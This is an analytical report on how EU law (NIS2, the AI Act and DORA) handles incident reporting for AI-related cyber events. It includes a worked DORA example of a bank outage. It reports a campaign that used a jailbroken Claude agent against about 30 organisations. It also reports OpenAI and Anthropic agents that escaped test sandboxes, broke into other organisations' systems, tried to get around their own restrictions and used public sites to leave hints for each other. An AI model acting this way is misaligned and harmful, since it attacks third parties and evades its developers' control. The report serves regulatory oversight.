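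In cybersecurity, integrity usually means that nobody has altered data or systems without permission. A customer who obtains a forbidden answer has not altered the model, so a regulator would need a broader definition to argue that the attackers compromised the service's "integrity" when they got Claude to do things that Anthropic had trained it to refuse. Article 23 counts considerable damage to other people and organisations when determining how serious an incident is, so a regulator could rely on that damage only if the provider's service had suffered an incident.

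Anthropic might have had to report the incident if the attackers had hijacked other customers' accounts, or if their requests had made Claude unavailable to everyone else. That would have depended on the thresholds for cloud providers.

NIS2 also requires companies to tell the users of their services how to protect themselves from a significant cyber threat that may affect them. This duty would not have helped most of the targets here, since an organisation can be attacked with Claude without being an Anthropic customer. The AI Act duty to report to the AI Office fits better, because the Code of Practice expressly covers cyberattacks that involve a model.

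### The voluntary routes

Article 30 of NIS2 lets any organisation notify a CSIRT or another national authority voluntarily, whether or not the directive covers it. Organisations outside the directive can report significant incidents, cyber threats and near misses. Covered organisations can also report incidents that are not significant. Anthropic could therefore have reported the campaign as a cyber threat without first deciding whether it was a cloud provider, and the targets that blocked the attackers could have reported near misses.

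Authorities must handle a voluntary notification under the same procedure as a mandatory one, although they may deal with mandatory ones first. Anthropic could have named the model, the targets and the banned accounts in a notification. If the notification concerned several EU countries, the authority would normally have passed the information to them and to ENISA. An organisation that reports voluntarily takes on no new obligations as a result, but it can still face a criminal investigation.

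Under Article 29, organisations can instead exchange information directly, including indicators of compromise and details about particular attackers. They do this within communities of covered organisations and, where relevant, their suppliers. A model provider could join as a supplier and warn every member at once. Sharing is voluntary, but covered organisations must tell the authorities when they join or leave such an arrangement.

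Few organisations seem to use this option well. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports that in ENISA's 2026 assessment of EU cybersecurity, covered organisations scored 26.30 out of 100 for sharing information with their peers, compared with an EU average of 71.53 for cybersecurity overall. ENISA wants more companies to join the information-sharing centres that already exist in many industries.

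Whether Anthropic used either route is unknown, because "relevant authorities" and "industry partners" could be in any country.

### ENISA's figures on AI-assisted attacks

ENISA (2026) published its latest annual Threat Landscape in September. Help Net Security's *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (2026) reports that it covers 8,257 incidents from 2025, which ENISA gathered mainly from open sources. ENISA's press release, *Exploring the evolution of the cyber threat landscape*, also mentions anonymised information from EU countries and from members of an ENISA partnership programme.

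Attacks that flood a website with traffic made up 51.3% of the incidents, and unauthorised access 39.5%. ENISA gives no percentage for AI in its summary, but says criminals, state-linked groups and people who spread disinformation all continued to adopt it. They used it for phishing, fraud, malicious code and other purposes, but "often in a supporting role", according to Professional Security's *EU Threat Landscape*. The campaign Anthropic disclosed was unusual for 2025 because AI had more than a supporting role in it.

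It would be hard to count AI-assisted attacks reliably from this data. ENISA could identify how the intruder got in for only 5.2% of unauthorised-access cases (about 170 of roughly 3,260). Investigators who do not know how an attacker got in are unlikely to know which AI model the attacker used.

In the previous edition, AI-assisted phishing accounted for more than 80% of the social engineering (attacks that trick people) observed worldwide, according to Security Affairs' *Reading the ENISA Threat Landscape 2025 report*. This figure is global and covers only one type of attack, so it does not measure the share of EU incidents that involved AI.

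None of these findings is a count from mandatory NIS2 reports. Some of the anonymised information from EU countries may have come from NIS2 notifications, but ENISA's description of its method does not identify which. The figures also stop at the end of 2025, before the more capable models of 2026. ENISA rated the threat to the EU as "substantial" for the two years to July 2026, but Help Net Security notes that this rating does not yet take AI into account.

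The campaign almost certainly appears in an official European report, the *Threat Landscape Report 2025* by CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions. The report describes a "reportedly China-linked" attacker who directed "a jailbroken agentic AI system" against 30 organisations and broke into a few. "Jailbroken" means that the attacker had bypassed the system's safeguards. The report does not name Claude, and the word "reportedly" suggests that CERT-EU relied on public accounts.

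### Whether defenders need to know the model

Knowing which model an attacker used is of little use to a security team during an intrusion. The team has to close the hole, replace stolen passwords and find out what is missing, whether a person or an AI carried out the attack. Attackers can also switch models within a day, and Anthropic thinks the campaign probably reflects how attackers use the most advanced models generally. Many organisations also have more basic problems. In an ENISA survey, 45% of companies that manage IT for others took more than three months to install critical security updates on critical systems.

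This objection is largely right for the individual victim but much weaker for everyone else. Anthropic connected about 30 targets because it could see the accounts behind the attacks, whereas a CSIRT with two or three separate reports might have treated them as unrelated. A victim that suspects a particular model was used can ask the model's provider to search for the account, ban it and warn other targets. The provider may also be able to tell the victim what the attackers were looking for.

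Public authorities also need this information to judge which safeguards fail in practice. Mondaq's *EU Commission Publishes Cybersecurity And AI Action Plan* describes the Commission's July 2026 plan, which includes an EU capacity to evaluate AI models, including on cybersecurity, by 2027. The evaluators could test a model more usefully if they knew how attackers had already misused it.

Most victims could not name the model on a NIS2 form. It would be more useful to ask them about signs of automation, the time of the attack and any indicators of compromise, which they can observe. If someone passed the answers on to the model's provider, the provider could compare them with its own records.

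## What OpenAI and Anthropic reported to the AI Office in 2026

Between July and September 2026, four episodes became public in which AI agents run by OpenAI or Anthropic did things on other people's systems that the companies had not intended. The episodes tested the AI Act's requirement that developers of systemic-risk models report serious incidents to the AI Office.

| Episode | Who discovered it | When the AI Office knew | Formal report |
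|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, July | Hugging Face found the break-in, and OpenAI then traced it to its own agents | Before OpenAI's announcement on 21 July | Yes |
| Anthropic's test incidents | Anthropic, in a review of its past tests | Before Anthropic's announcement on 30 July | Probably |
| German developer wiki, May to July | Four outside researchers | By 7 September | Disputed |
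| RubyGems, May | Outside researchers | By mid-September | None by 18 September |

### The July briefings

Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents privately before going public, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced the link the next day, so the AI Office probably heard within about a day. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists both companies among the signatories of the Code of Practice, which allows five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach.

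Anthropic reviewed its own records of more than 141,000 tests and discovered that three versions of Claude had entered the systems of three organisations, according to Știrile ProTV's *UE a discutat cu OpenAI şi Anthropic după incidentele cibernetice*. Anthropic said the models had not escaped; a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left them connected to the internet. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the models got in by fairly simple means, such as weak passwords. Anthropic did not name the organisations and said only that it had contacted them or tried to, so the Commission may have known about the break-ins before some of the victims did.

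The private briefings in July may not have been the formal reports that the Code describes. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* called them voluntary, and one official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally. OpenAI did notify the AI Office of the Hugging Face intrusion under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

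There is less evidence about Anthropic. In November, journalists asked Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology policy, whether the two companies had reported incidents of this kind to the AI Office. She said they had, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), but did not address each case separately. The reports are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether they contain the information the Code requires.

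### The German developer wiki

Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, to store results, send each other links and answers, and leave hints for later agents. Some also tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit security flaws in the site. The researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen investigated the activity and, according to ABC Color, counted 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents.

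The story broke around the start of September. On 7 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission was fully aware of the incident, had received an incident report from OpenAI and was examining it. He would not say when the report had arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which cites Reuters, took this to be a report about the wiki. It also noted that the date matters because the Act requires providers to report "without undue delay".

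Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face intrusion but not the wiki. Both accounts could be right about what Regnier said. He confirmed "an incident report" from OpenAI but did not name its subject in the remarks ABC Color quotes. If he meant the report on Hugging Face, reporters who had just heard him discuss the wiki could easily have misunderstood him.

Euractiv's version is somewhat more likely, because it distinguishes the episodes by name and Euractiv had covered the Commission's warning in early September that companies should take incident reports seriously. This isn't conclusive, because the spokesperson's confirmation in the later article concerned RubyGems, and Euractiv relied on its own earlier story for the wiki. Neither the Commission nor OpenAI appears to have publicly settled the matter.

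Even if OpenAI did file a report about the wiki, it may have been late. The agents' activity there ended on 2 July, two months before the story became public. The Code's reporting period would have started when OpenAI learned of its agents' involvement, and OpenAI has not disclosed that date.

### RubyGems

RubyGems is a public registry of packages for the programming language Ruby. On 11 September, independent security researchers published an account of how OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May, in part by trying to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the attempts to exploit flaws.

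The Commission reacted quickly. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the German news site Heise, reported a spokesman as saying it was high time for AI companies to put their affairs in order. The same article mentions that agents had used RubyGems to communicate before the break-in at Hugging Face. A spokesperson then told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the episode and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had not filed a formal incident report.

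Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, since the one case it had clearly reported was also the gravest. That is plausible, but OpenAI may also not have known what its agents had done until outsiders told it. Virkkunen said in November that the companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing. A clearer definition would help with narrow reading of the term, but not with incidents a company hasn't noticed, which call for better monitoring.

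A company may also delay reporting an incident until it has finished investigating. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes such a case in Australia. After discovering that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, OpenAI waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed further cases of unexpected behaviour by its models and announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster.

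### Which episodes were serious incidents

None of the four episodes is known to have injured anyone or irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. An episode would therefore meet the definition in Article 3(49) only if it involved serious harm to property or an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

The Hugging Face intrusion comes closest, because code and data were stolen and repairs cost money. But the Act does not specify whether "property" includes code and data or the cost of repairs. An infringement of data protection law is also possible, if the datasets or search records contained personal data that somebody had failed to protect as the law requires. An agent is easier to regard as an AI system than a model on its own, which helps the case for coverage.

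In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published in Lawfare, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite the same article for the view that the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover the attack, because none of the four harms followed. These views can both be true, because a signatory of the Code has to report serious cybersecurity breaches even where the definition alone might not require it. Fischer and Presta add that Commission guidelines also treat such breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding.

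The facts readily support the second half of Bastians and Herbosch's argument. The attack on Hugging Face succeeded, the company noticed it and made it public, one of the two models went on sale the same month, and the developer had signed the Code. A later case might have none of these features. Meta, for example, has not signed the Code. If an unreleased Meta model moved through other companies' systems without doing measurable damage, Meta could argue that it had nothing to report.

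Anthropic's incidents fit the Code's category of cybersecurity breaches if the breaches were serious. Claude gained unauthorised access, but little is known about what it reached or changed. Under the Act's definition alone, the case for reporting them is weaker than for Hugging Face, unless one of the three organisations suffered substantial damage.

The wiki is a harder case because the harm was spread across many small edits. One unwanted edit to a dormant website is trivial, but more than 14,000 could ruin the site for its owner. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) had warned of this kind of problem in January. It criticised the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents for assuming that one system causes one event, and asked the Commission to cover harm that builds up through interactions between systems.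 The guidance would not have governed OpenAI's report, but the underlying definition is the same. Even taken together, the edits seem hard to call "serious harm to property" when few people still used the wiki. The attempts to exploit the site's security flaws would be a better reason to report, if any of them succeeded.

There was no incident to report if OpenAI's account of RubyGems is right. The researchers' account implies at least an attempted attack, but unless it succeeded, it would be only a near miss, which has no reporting deadline. The lack of a deadline is hard to justify for a registry like RubyGems, because an attacker who altered a popular package could reach many companies at once.

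If Euractiv is right about the wiki, the companies told the AI Office about the two episodes in which agents certainly broke into another organisation, but not the two in which a break-in is uncertain. This is a defensible reading of the Code, but it means the AI Office received no report on the earliest signs of trouble, which appeared in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

### The exemption for research and testing

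A company might also argue that the AI Act did not apply to these tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on AI systems and models before they are placed on the market or put into service. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent's accidental escape from a sandbox does not fit this definition well.

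The Commission responded to this objection in September, when it told MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model, including tests such as these, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. The Act's recitals partly support this argument. They exclude purely internal uses of a model only if these are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. They also say that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. However, they exclude models that a company has so far used only for research and development.

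In October the Commission put more weight on whether a model's escape affected the EU market. Regnier said that the Commission could enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a provider lost control in a way that affected the EU's internal market, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a more cautious statement from another official, who said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

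If the Act applies from the testing phase, the AI Office can ask whether OpenAI's sandbox was secure enough. If it applies only after an escape, the AI Office can mainly judge what the company did next, including how soon it reported. Either way, the company would have to report incidents, at least those that affect the EU. But the Act has no rule stating that an escape ends the exemption, so a company could challenge both positions in court.

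A third argument avoids this difficulty. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The argument is strongest for a model already on the market, because its developer is already subject to Article 55 and tests of it no longer take place before release. One of the Claude models, Mythos 5, was available to a limited number of partners at the time of Anthropic's announcement. The argument is much weaker for the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

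Critics of the Commission mostly want the law to change. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the AI Act, wrote that the current rules do not apply to the testing phase and leave Europeans "unprotected". Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member who also worked on the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach does not give companies enough legal certainty. He thinks the danger begins when a technology exists, before anyone launches it as a product, and that the Act would need an update if the exemption turned out to be broad. Arnold and Llerena similarly want American state laws to cover unreleased models.

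Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, thinks the existing text is sufficient. He told MLex that nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment. He is surely right on policy, since an exemption meant to protect laboratory work makes little sense for an attack on an outside company. But the critics have a point about the wording, and only a court can decide how far the exemption goes.

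Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer and member of Ireland's AI Advisory Council, told MLex that the AI Office can't keep a model off the European market and can ultimately only impose fines. This is partly right. The Commission can request under Article 93 of the AI Act that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it relies on the threat of a fine under Article 101 to make the provider comply.

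### The AI Office's requests for information

The Commission first used its new enforcement powers in late August, but sources disagree on the exact date. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, while a legal analysis on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly correct for the first requests, because Mätzler's law firm represents model providers and *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already been sent requests.

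According to Mondaq, the requests fell into two groups. The first went to developers of advanced models and covered security, evaluations by outside experts, and monitoring after release. The second covered transparency and copyright, and went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which include incident reporting.

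A request for information is a preliminary step and does not imply wrongdoing. It must include a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline. According to Mondaq, a provider of a general-purpose model can be fined for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer.

The Commission did not name the companies at first. On 9 October it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. That day Virkkunen met the scientific panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office, to discuss incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and organisations that test models. Euronews reported the following week that the AI Office had sent its requests after judging OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*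 (2026).

The first requests dealt mainly with general safeguards. Questions about the incidents themselves followed on Friday 6 November, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon three days later. Bloomberg's sources place these questions in October, but Virkkunen was speaking within days of the event. She said the AI Office had seen the companies' incident reports but still had no overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press.

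Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises what the Commission asked:

- how many incidents had happened;
- where the EU was affected;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response;
- what they knew about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The first two questions imply that the companies either had not reported some episodes or had left out details that the AI Office needed. The Code already requires a report to describe the chain of events, the harm and who suffered it, so with complete reports on every episode, the AI Office could have counted the incidents and identified most of the victims by itself.

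Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against them that month, although the decision could slip to January. Fischer and Presta wrote that the AI Office had already opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident. The Commission, however, told Bloomberg that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

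### Whether other authorities alerted the AI Office

No public source shows that a cybersecurity, financial or platform authority told the AI Office about any of the four episodes. When Virkkunen explained how the Commission had learned of such incidents, she mentioned the companies' own reports and the press. Authorities usually keep the notifications they receive confidential, so one may exist, but in each case there are reasons to doubt it.

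Hugging Face probably had no NIS2 duty to report, and the only authorities it is known to have contacted were law enforcement agencies. Any of Anthropic's three victims might have had to report under NIS2 if it was a covered organisation in the EU and had noticed the intrusion. In the autumn, the Commission was still asking whether the incidents had affected organisations based in the EU, which suggests that no national authority had told it of a victim.

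A dormant wiki is unlikely to meet the size threshold in NIS2. It might fall under the DSA as a hosting service, but none of the known activity threatened anyone's life or safety. RubyGems raises questions under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act's reporting duties began on 11 September, about four months after the events and the same day the researchers published their findings. DORA had no role, since no financial firm is known to be among the victims.

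The only recorded contact with a cybersecurity authority is with ENISA. The Commission told MLex in September that it was working with the agency on the issue. By then the Commission already knew about the Hugging Face, Anthropic and wiki episodes, and nothing indicates that ENISA had alerted the Commission to them.

People outside the companies can now report problems to the AI Office directly. Around the time its enforcement powers began, the Office opened a complaint tool, a confidential tool for whistleblowers and a reporting channel for downstream providers, according to Mätzler. The owner of a website full of agents' messages could use the complaint tool without working out which cybersecurity law applies. The researchers published the wiki and RubyGems findings on their own websites, and it is not known whether they also contacted the AI Office.

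## DORA when a bank's AI service fails

None of the four episodes is known to have affected a financial firm, so this section follows a report under DORA through an invented example. A bank with 2 million clients checks payments for fraud with a screening tool from a software vendor. The vendor built the tool on a systemic-risk model and reaches the model through the provider's API, which runs on a cloud company's servers. At 09:00 on Thursday 14 January 2027, the API stops responding. The bank does not release payments without a fraud score, so 240,000 clients who try to pay cannot do so until the API recovers at noon.

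DORA covers technology failures as well as attacks. It defines an ICT-related incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's systems and harms its data or services. Under EU cybersecurity law, a system's security includes its availability, so an outage can qualify even if nobody has broken in and no data has leaked.

### Classifying the outage

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the test for a major ICT-related incident. The incident must affect critical services, which include any financial service that requires authorisation, such as payments. It must also normally reach at least two of six thresholds.

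| Threshold | The invented outage |
|---|---|
| More than 10% of the clients who use the service, or more than 100,000 of them (there are similar tests for transactions and financial counterparties) | Met: 240,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 12%, and 240,000 is more than 100,000 |
| Downtime of more than 2 hours for systems that support critical or important functions, or an incident longer than 24 hours | Met: 3 hours of downtime |
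| Damage to reputation, such as media coverage or repeated complaints from different clients | Probably met |
| Costs and losses above €100,000 | Probably met: about €0.42 for each affected client would be enough |
| Impact in two or more EU countries | Unknown |
| Loss of data that harms the business, or malicious access that may lead to such a loss | Not met |

The number of clients affected and the downtime are enough to make the outage major. The percentage of clients affected would be higher if some of the bank's clients never used its payment service, because the regulation counts only users of the affected service. With 1.5 million users, for example, it would be 240,000 ÷ 1,500,000, or 16%.

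The downtime threshold is easier to avoid. If the bank had switched to an older fraud filter after 110 minutes and cleared the waiting payments at once, the downtime would have stayed under two hours. The bank would then have had to report the outage only if it also attracted press coverage, caused repeated complaints, cost more than €100,000 or reached another threshold. If the delayed payments had instead gone through only at 15:00, the backlog would have extended the downtime to six hours.

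As under NIS2, several short outages can count together as one major incident. The bank would have to treat them this way if the API failed twice within six months for the same apparent reason and the failures together met the test. Banks must check for such patterns every month, although the smallest firms are exempt.

Any successful malicious access to a bank's systems that may lead to data losses is a major incident, even if it meets no other threshold, such as the number of clients affected. Portfolio's *Léptek a hatóságok a történelmi léptékű támadások után* (2026) reports that hackers stole about €100 million from the French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa. An attack like that would probably qualify on the access alone, and it would also easily exceed the cost threshold.

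A bank is much more likely to file a report under DORA when an AI service stops than when it stays online but gives bad answers. If an update made the fraud model reject thousands of legitimate payments, the affected clients and the partial loss of service would both count towards the reporting criteria. But the bank could argue that the security of its systems had not been compromised, since the software was running as designed. If the update instead made the model miss fraud, no client would be locked out, and the bank might not discover the losses until weeks later.

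### The three reports

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* sets the deadlines. Suppose the bank notices the outage at 09:05, the downtime passes two hours at 11:00, and the bank classifies the outage as major at 11:30.

| Report | Latest time | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Initial notification | Thursday 14 January, 15:30 | 4 hours after classification, which comes before the limit of 24 hours after the bank noticed |
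| Intermediate report | Sunday 17 January, 15:30 | 72 hours after the initial notification, if the bank sent that at the last moment |
| Final report | Wednesday 17 February | One month after the intermediate report, if the bank sent that on the Sunday |

A smaller investment firm can normally send a report due on a Sunday by noon on Monday. A bank can do this only for the final report, not the first two. A bank that is slow to classify an incident gets more time. If it decides only on Friday afternoon that the outage was major, it has four hours from then to report, even though 24 hours have already passed.

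The initial notification covers basic facts, including how the bank discovered the incident, which thresholds the incident met, whether the bank activated its emergency plan and, if known, where the incident began. By Thursday afternoon the bank would probably know from the vendor that the model's API had failed, but it might not know why.

The intermediate report adds the figures: 240,000 clients, 12% of users and three hours of downtime. It also covers the business processes affected and any temporary measures, such as returning to the older filter. The bank must send this report even if nothing has changed since Thursday. Because the service recovered the same day, the bank could also send the first two reports together by 15:30 on Thursday.

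The final report explains the root cause, the permanent fix, the costs and the lessons learnt. Only the model provider, or the cloud company behind it, can find out why the API failed, and its explanation has to reach the bank through the vendor. If the provider tells its customers only that it had a "server problem", the bank can say little more about the original fault, though it could still describe its own failings in detail, such as the lack of a working fallback.

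### Which company the bank would name

All three reports use the same form, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025) sets out in 76 numbered fields. No field is specifically for AI or a model's name, but the bank can use several of them to identify an outside supplier or a cause.

| Field | Content | Likely entry in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | Description of the incident, with the names of any third-party providers affected, if known | The vendor, and perhaps the model provider |
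| 2.8 | Name and identification code of the third-party provider where the incident originated | The vendor or the model provider |
| 3.29 | Affected hardware and software, with version and outside supplier where available | The screening tool and its vendor, perhaps the cloud host |
| 4.1 and 4.2 | Cause, chosen from fixed lists | "External event" and "third-party failures" |
| 4.5 | Root cause and sequence of events, in the bank's own words | The failure of the model's API |

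Field 2.8 is the most important of these, and the bank must complete it if the incident began outside the bank. The instructions refer to the third-party provider from which the incident "originates" but do not specify how far down the supply chain the bank should look. On a literal reading, the bank should name the model provider, because the vendor's tool stopped only when the API did. If a fault at the cloud company had brought down the API, the bank would have to name the cloud company instead.

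In practice the bank would probably enter the vendor, because it has a contract with the vendor and knows its identification code. It may have neither for the model provider. A careful bank would name the model provider in field 4.5, where it must describe the sequence of events. The cloud host would probably appear only if it had caused the outage or if the bank listed it among the affected infrastructure. The bank can correct earlier entries in later reports, so it could replace the vendor's name in February if it had learned more by then.

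The fixed lists of causes are less informative. "Third-party failures" covers a broken API, a cut cable and a bankrupt supplier. If a model gave wrong answers, the bank could choose "software performance" or "insufficient software testing", depending on what it thought caused the errors. Field 3.25 lists attack techniques such as phishing and ransomware but has no option for an attacker's use of AI. The bank could mention that only under "other" or in a description.

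Field 3.31 records which other authorities the bank has informed. The options are the police, a CSIRT, a data protection authority, a national cybersecurity agency, "none" and "other". A bank that had contacted the AI Office could select "other", but it has no reason under DORA to do so.

Sometimes a supplier reports for its customers. If the vendor sold its tool to several small banks in one country, it could file a single report covering all of them, provided that:

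- a technology supplier caused the incident;
- each bank had classified it as major and had outsourced its reporting to the vendor;
- the same authority supervised all the banks and allowed this kind of report.

The largest banks, which the European Central Bank (ECB) classes as significant, must always report individually. A joint report would be more likely than an individual one to include the model's name, because the vendor knows which model its tool uses.

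### Where the report goes and what the register adds

The bank sends its reports to its financial supervisor, which forwards the details to the European Banking Authority, the ECB where relevant, and the national cybersecurity authorities under NIS2. The supervisor must pass on the same information it received, so these details are not anonymous, unlike the NIS2 summaries for ENISA. If the bank named the model provider, these recipients would see the name. The AI Office is not on DORA's list of recipients.

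Even if the bank named only the vendor, the supervisor might be able to identify the model provider from the register of technology service contracts that DORA requires every financial firm to keep. As Libnanews' *Bancos* notes, the register includes services that do not support a critical function. For services that do support one, the bank must also list the subcontractors on which the service effectively depends and rank each company by its place in the chain. In the example, the vendor would have rank 1, the model provider rank 2 and the cloud company rank 3.

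The register lists who supplies whom, but not what went wrong. It can also be out of date, since supervisors normally collect it once a year and a vendor can switch to another model in an afternoon. If the vendor split requests between two providers' models, the supervisor would know the possible sources of the fault but would still have to ask which one had failed.

### Who tells the model provider

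DORA requires banks to include certain terms in their contracts with technology suppliers. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, these include terms on incident notification, audit and inspection rights, cooperation with regulators and subcontracting, with stricter terms for services that support critical or important functions. The supplier must tell the bank when its service fails, and to do this properly it needs a similar promise from the model provider. A small supplier may struggle to get one from a company that offers all its customers the same standard terms.

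DORA does not require information to pass the other way, from the bank to the vendor and the model provider. The model provider would know at once that its API had failed, but the bank would not have to tell it or the vendor that 240,000 people could not pay. The bank would have a commercial reason to complain to the vendor, and the vendor to complain to the model provider, but by the time the complaint reached the provider, it might be a refund request that did not mention the bank's clients.

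The model provider would probably have to report the same outage under NIS2 if its API counts as a cloud service, because the outage lasted more than 30 minutes. That report would describe the failed API from the provider's side and might not mention any bank. The two reports could reach authorities in different countries without anyone connecting them, at least until the proposed single entry point exists.

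The AI Act would probably not require a third report. It leaves some incidents at financial firms to financial law, and a three-hour outage followed by full recovery is unlikely to count as a serious incident that the model provider must report to the AI Office.

### What the 2025 figures count

In June 2026, the European Supervisory Authorities, the EU's three agencies for supervising banking, insurance and securities markets, published the first figures on how often financial firms report such failures. Their annual overview under DORA, the *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), counted 3,383 major incidents in 2025, an average of 0.18 per firm covered by the law. More than 60% were at banks, and another 16% were at payment companies.

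Third parties caused 29% of the incidents, or about 980. System failures made up 51% of incidents and cybersecurity incidents 10%, though firms could choose more than one type. The invented outage would have been one of the larger incidents, because almost 60% affected fewer than 1,000 clients.

The overview does not list AI among the causes it counts. It mentions AI only to warn that firms must keep up their security standards because attackers might use highly capable AI tools. The supervisors took their categories from the reporting form, which has no entry for AI, so an outage like the invented one would appear under external events and in the 29% for third parties. Someone would have to search the firms' own descriptions to find out how many of the roughly 980 incidents involved a model.

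The total can include the same event many times. If one supplier's failure causes a major incident at 40 banks, each bank normally has to report it. In February 2025 a faulty storage component stopped T2, the Eurosystem's main payment system, for about ten hours, and the monthly total rose as firms across the EU reported the consequences. A blackout in Spain and Portugal had a similar effect in April. A long outage at a widely used model provider would probably cause a similar peak, and supervisors might notice the provider's role from the peak before they found it in the individual reports.

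The overview also leaves out about 15% of the incidents that firms notified, because their final reports had not arrived by 5 February 2026. Including them would bring the total to almost 4,000, although some may turn out not to have been major. Data quality was uneven in the first year. Some firms entered dates in a field meant for sums of money, and almost 40% of the reports listed no costs, which the supervisors suspect is due to reporting errors. Entries about a supplier's subcontractors are harder to get right and may be no more reliable.

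Two other figures appear to conflict with the 29%. BaFin, the German financial supervisor, received 733 incident reports in 2025 and found outside causes in about half of them, according to Cash.Online. In November 2026 the ECB said that around one in five incidents began at third-party providers, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026).

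| | European Supervisory Authorities | BaFin | ECB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | All financial firms under DORA | German financial firms | Euro area banks |
| Incidents | 3,383 major incidents from 2025 with a final report | 733 reports from 2025 | "Cyber incidents" |
| Outside causes | Technology suppliers, other financial firms and infrastructure providers | Service providers and other financial firms | Third-party providers |
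| Share | 29% | About half | About one in five |

BaFin's figure is probably higher partly because hundreds of German savings banks and cooperative banks share a few central IT companies. BaFin identified about 60 shared events, which led to 315 of the reports. Counting each shared event once gives about 478 events (733 − 315 + 60), of which 13% were shared. The incidents affected about 1,200 firms in all, more than the number of reports, presumably because some suppliers filed joint reports.

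According to EconoTimes, malicious actions made up only a small part of the major "cyber incidents" in the ECB's analysis. The term must therefore also include ordinary failures, so the ECB's one-in-five figure is not a share of attacks. The ECB's chart of root causes covers the start of 2025 to September 2026 and draws on DORA data, but it is unclear whether the one-in-five figure covers the same period.

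About 11% of the incident reports BaFin received concerned successful cyberattacks, and roughly 40% of those attacks hit a supplier rather than the financial firm itself. BaFin also warned that criminals increasingly use AI for phishing, but it did not say how many attacks were AI-assisted. All three sets of figures show that outside suppliers are a common source of problems, but none shows how often the supplier was an AI company.

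### The July 2026 statement on frontier AI

On 31 July 2026 the three European Supervisory Authorities published *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks*, which gives guidance on the most advanced AI models. It mainly concerns attackers who use AI to find and exploit software flaws faster than banks can fix them. The agencies encourage financial firms to prevent attacks, detect them sooner and recover from them better, in proportion to each firm's size and risks. An annex suggests measures such as continuous scanning for flaws, faster security updates and stronger backups, but adds no new requirements.

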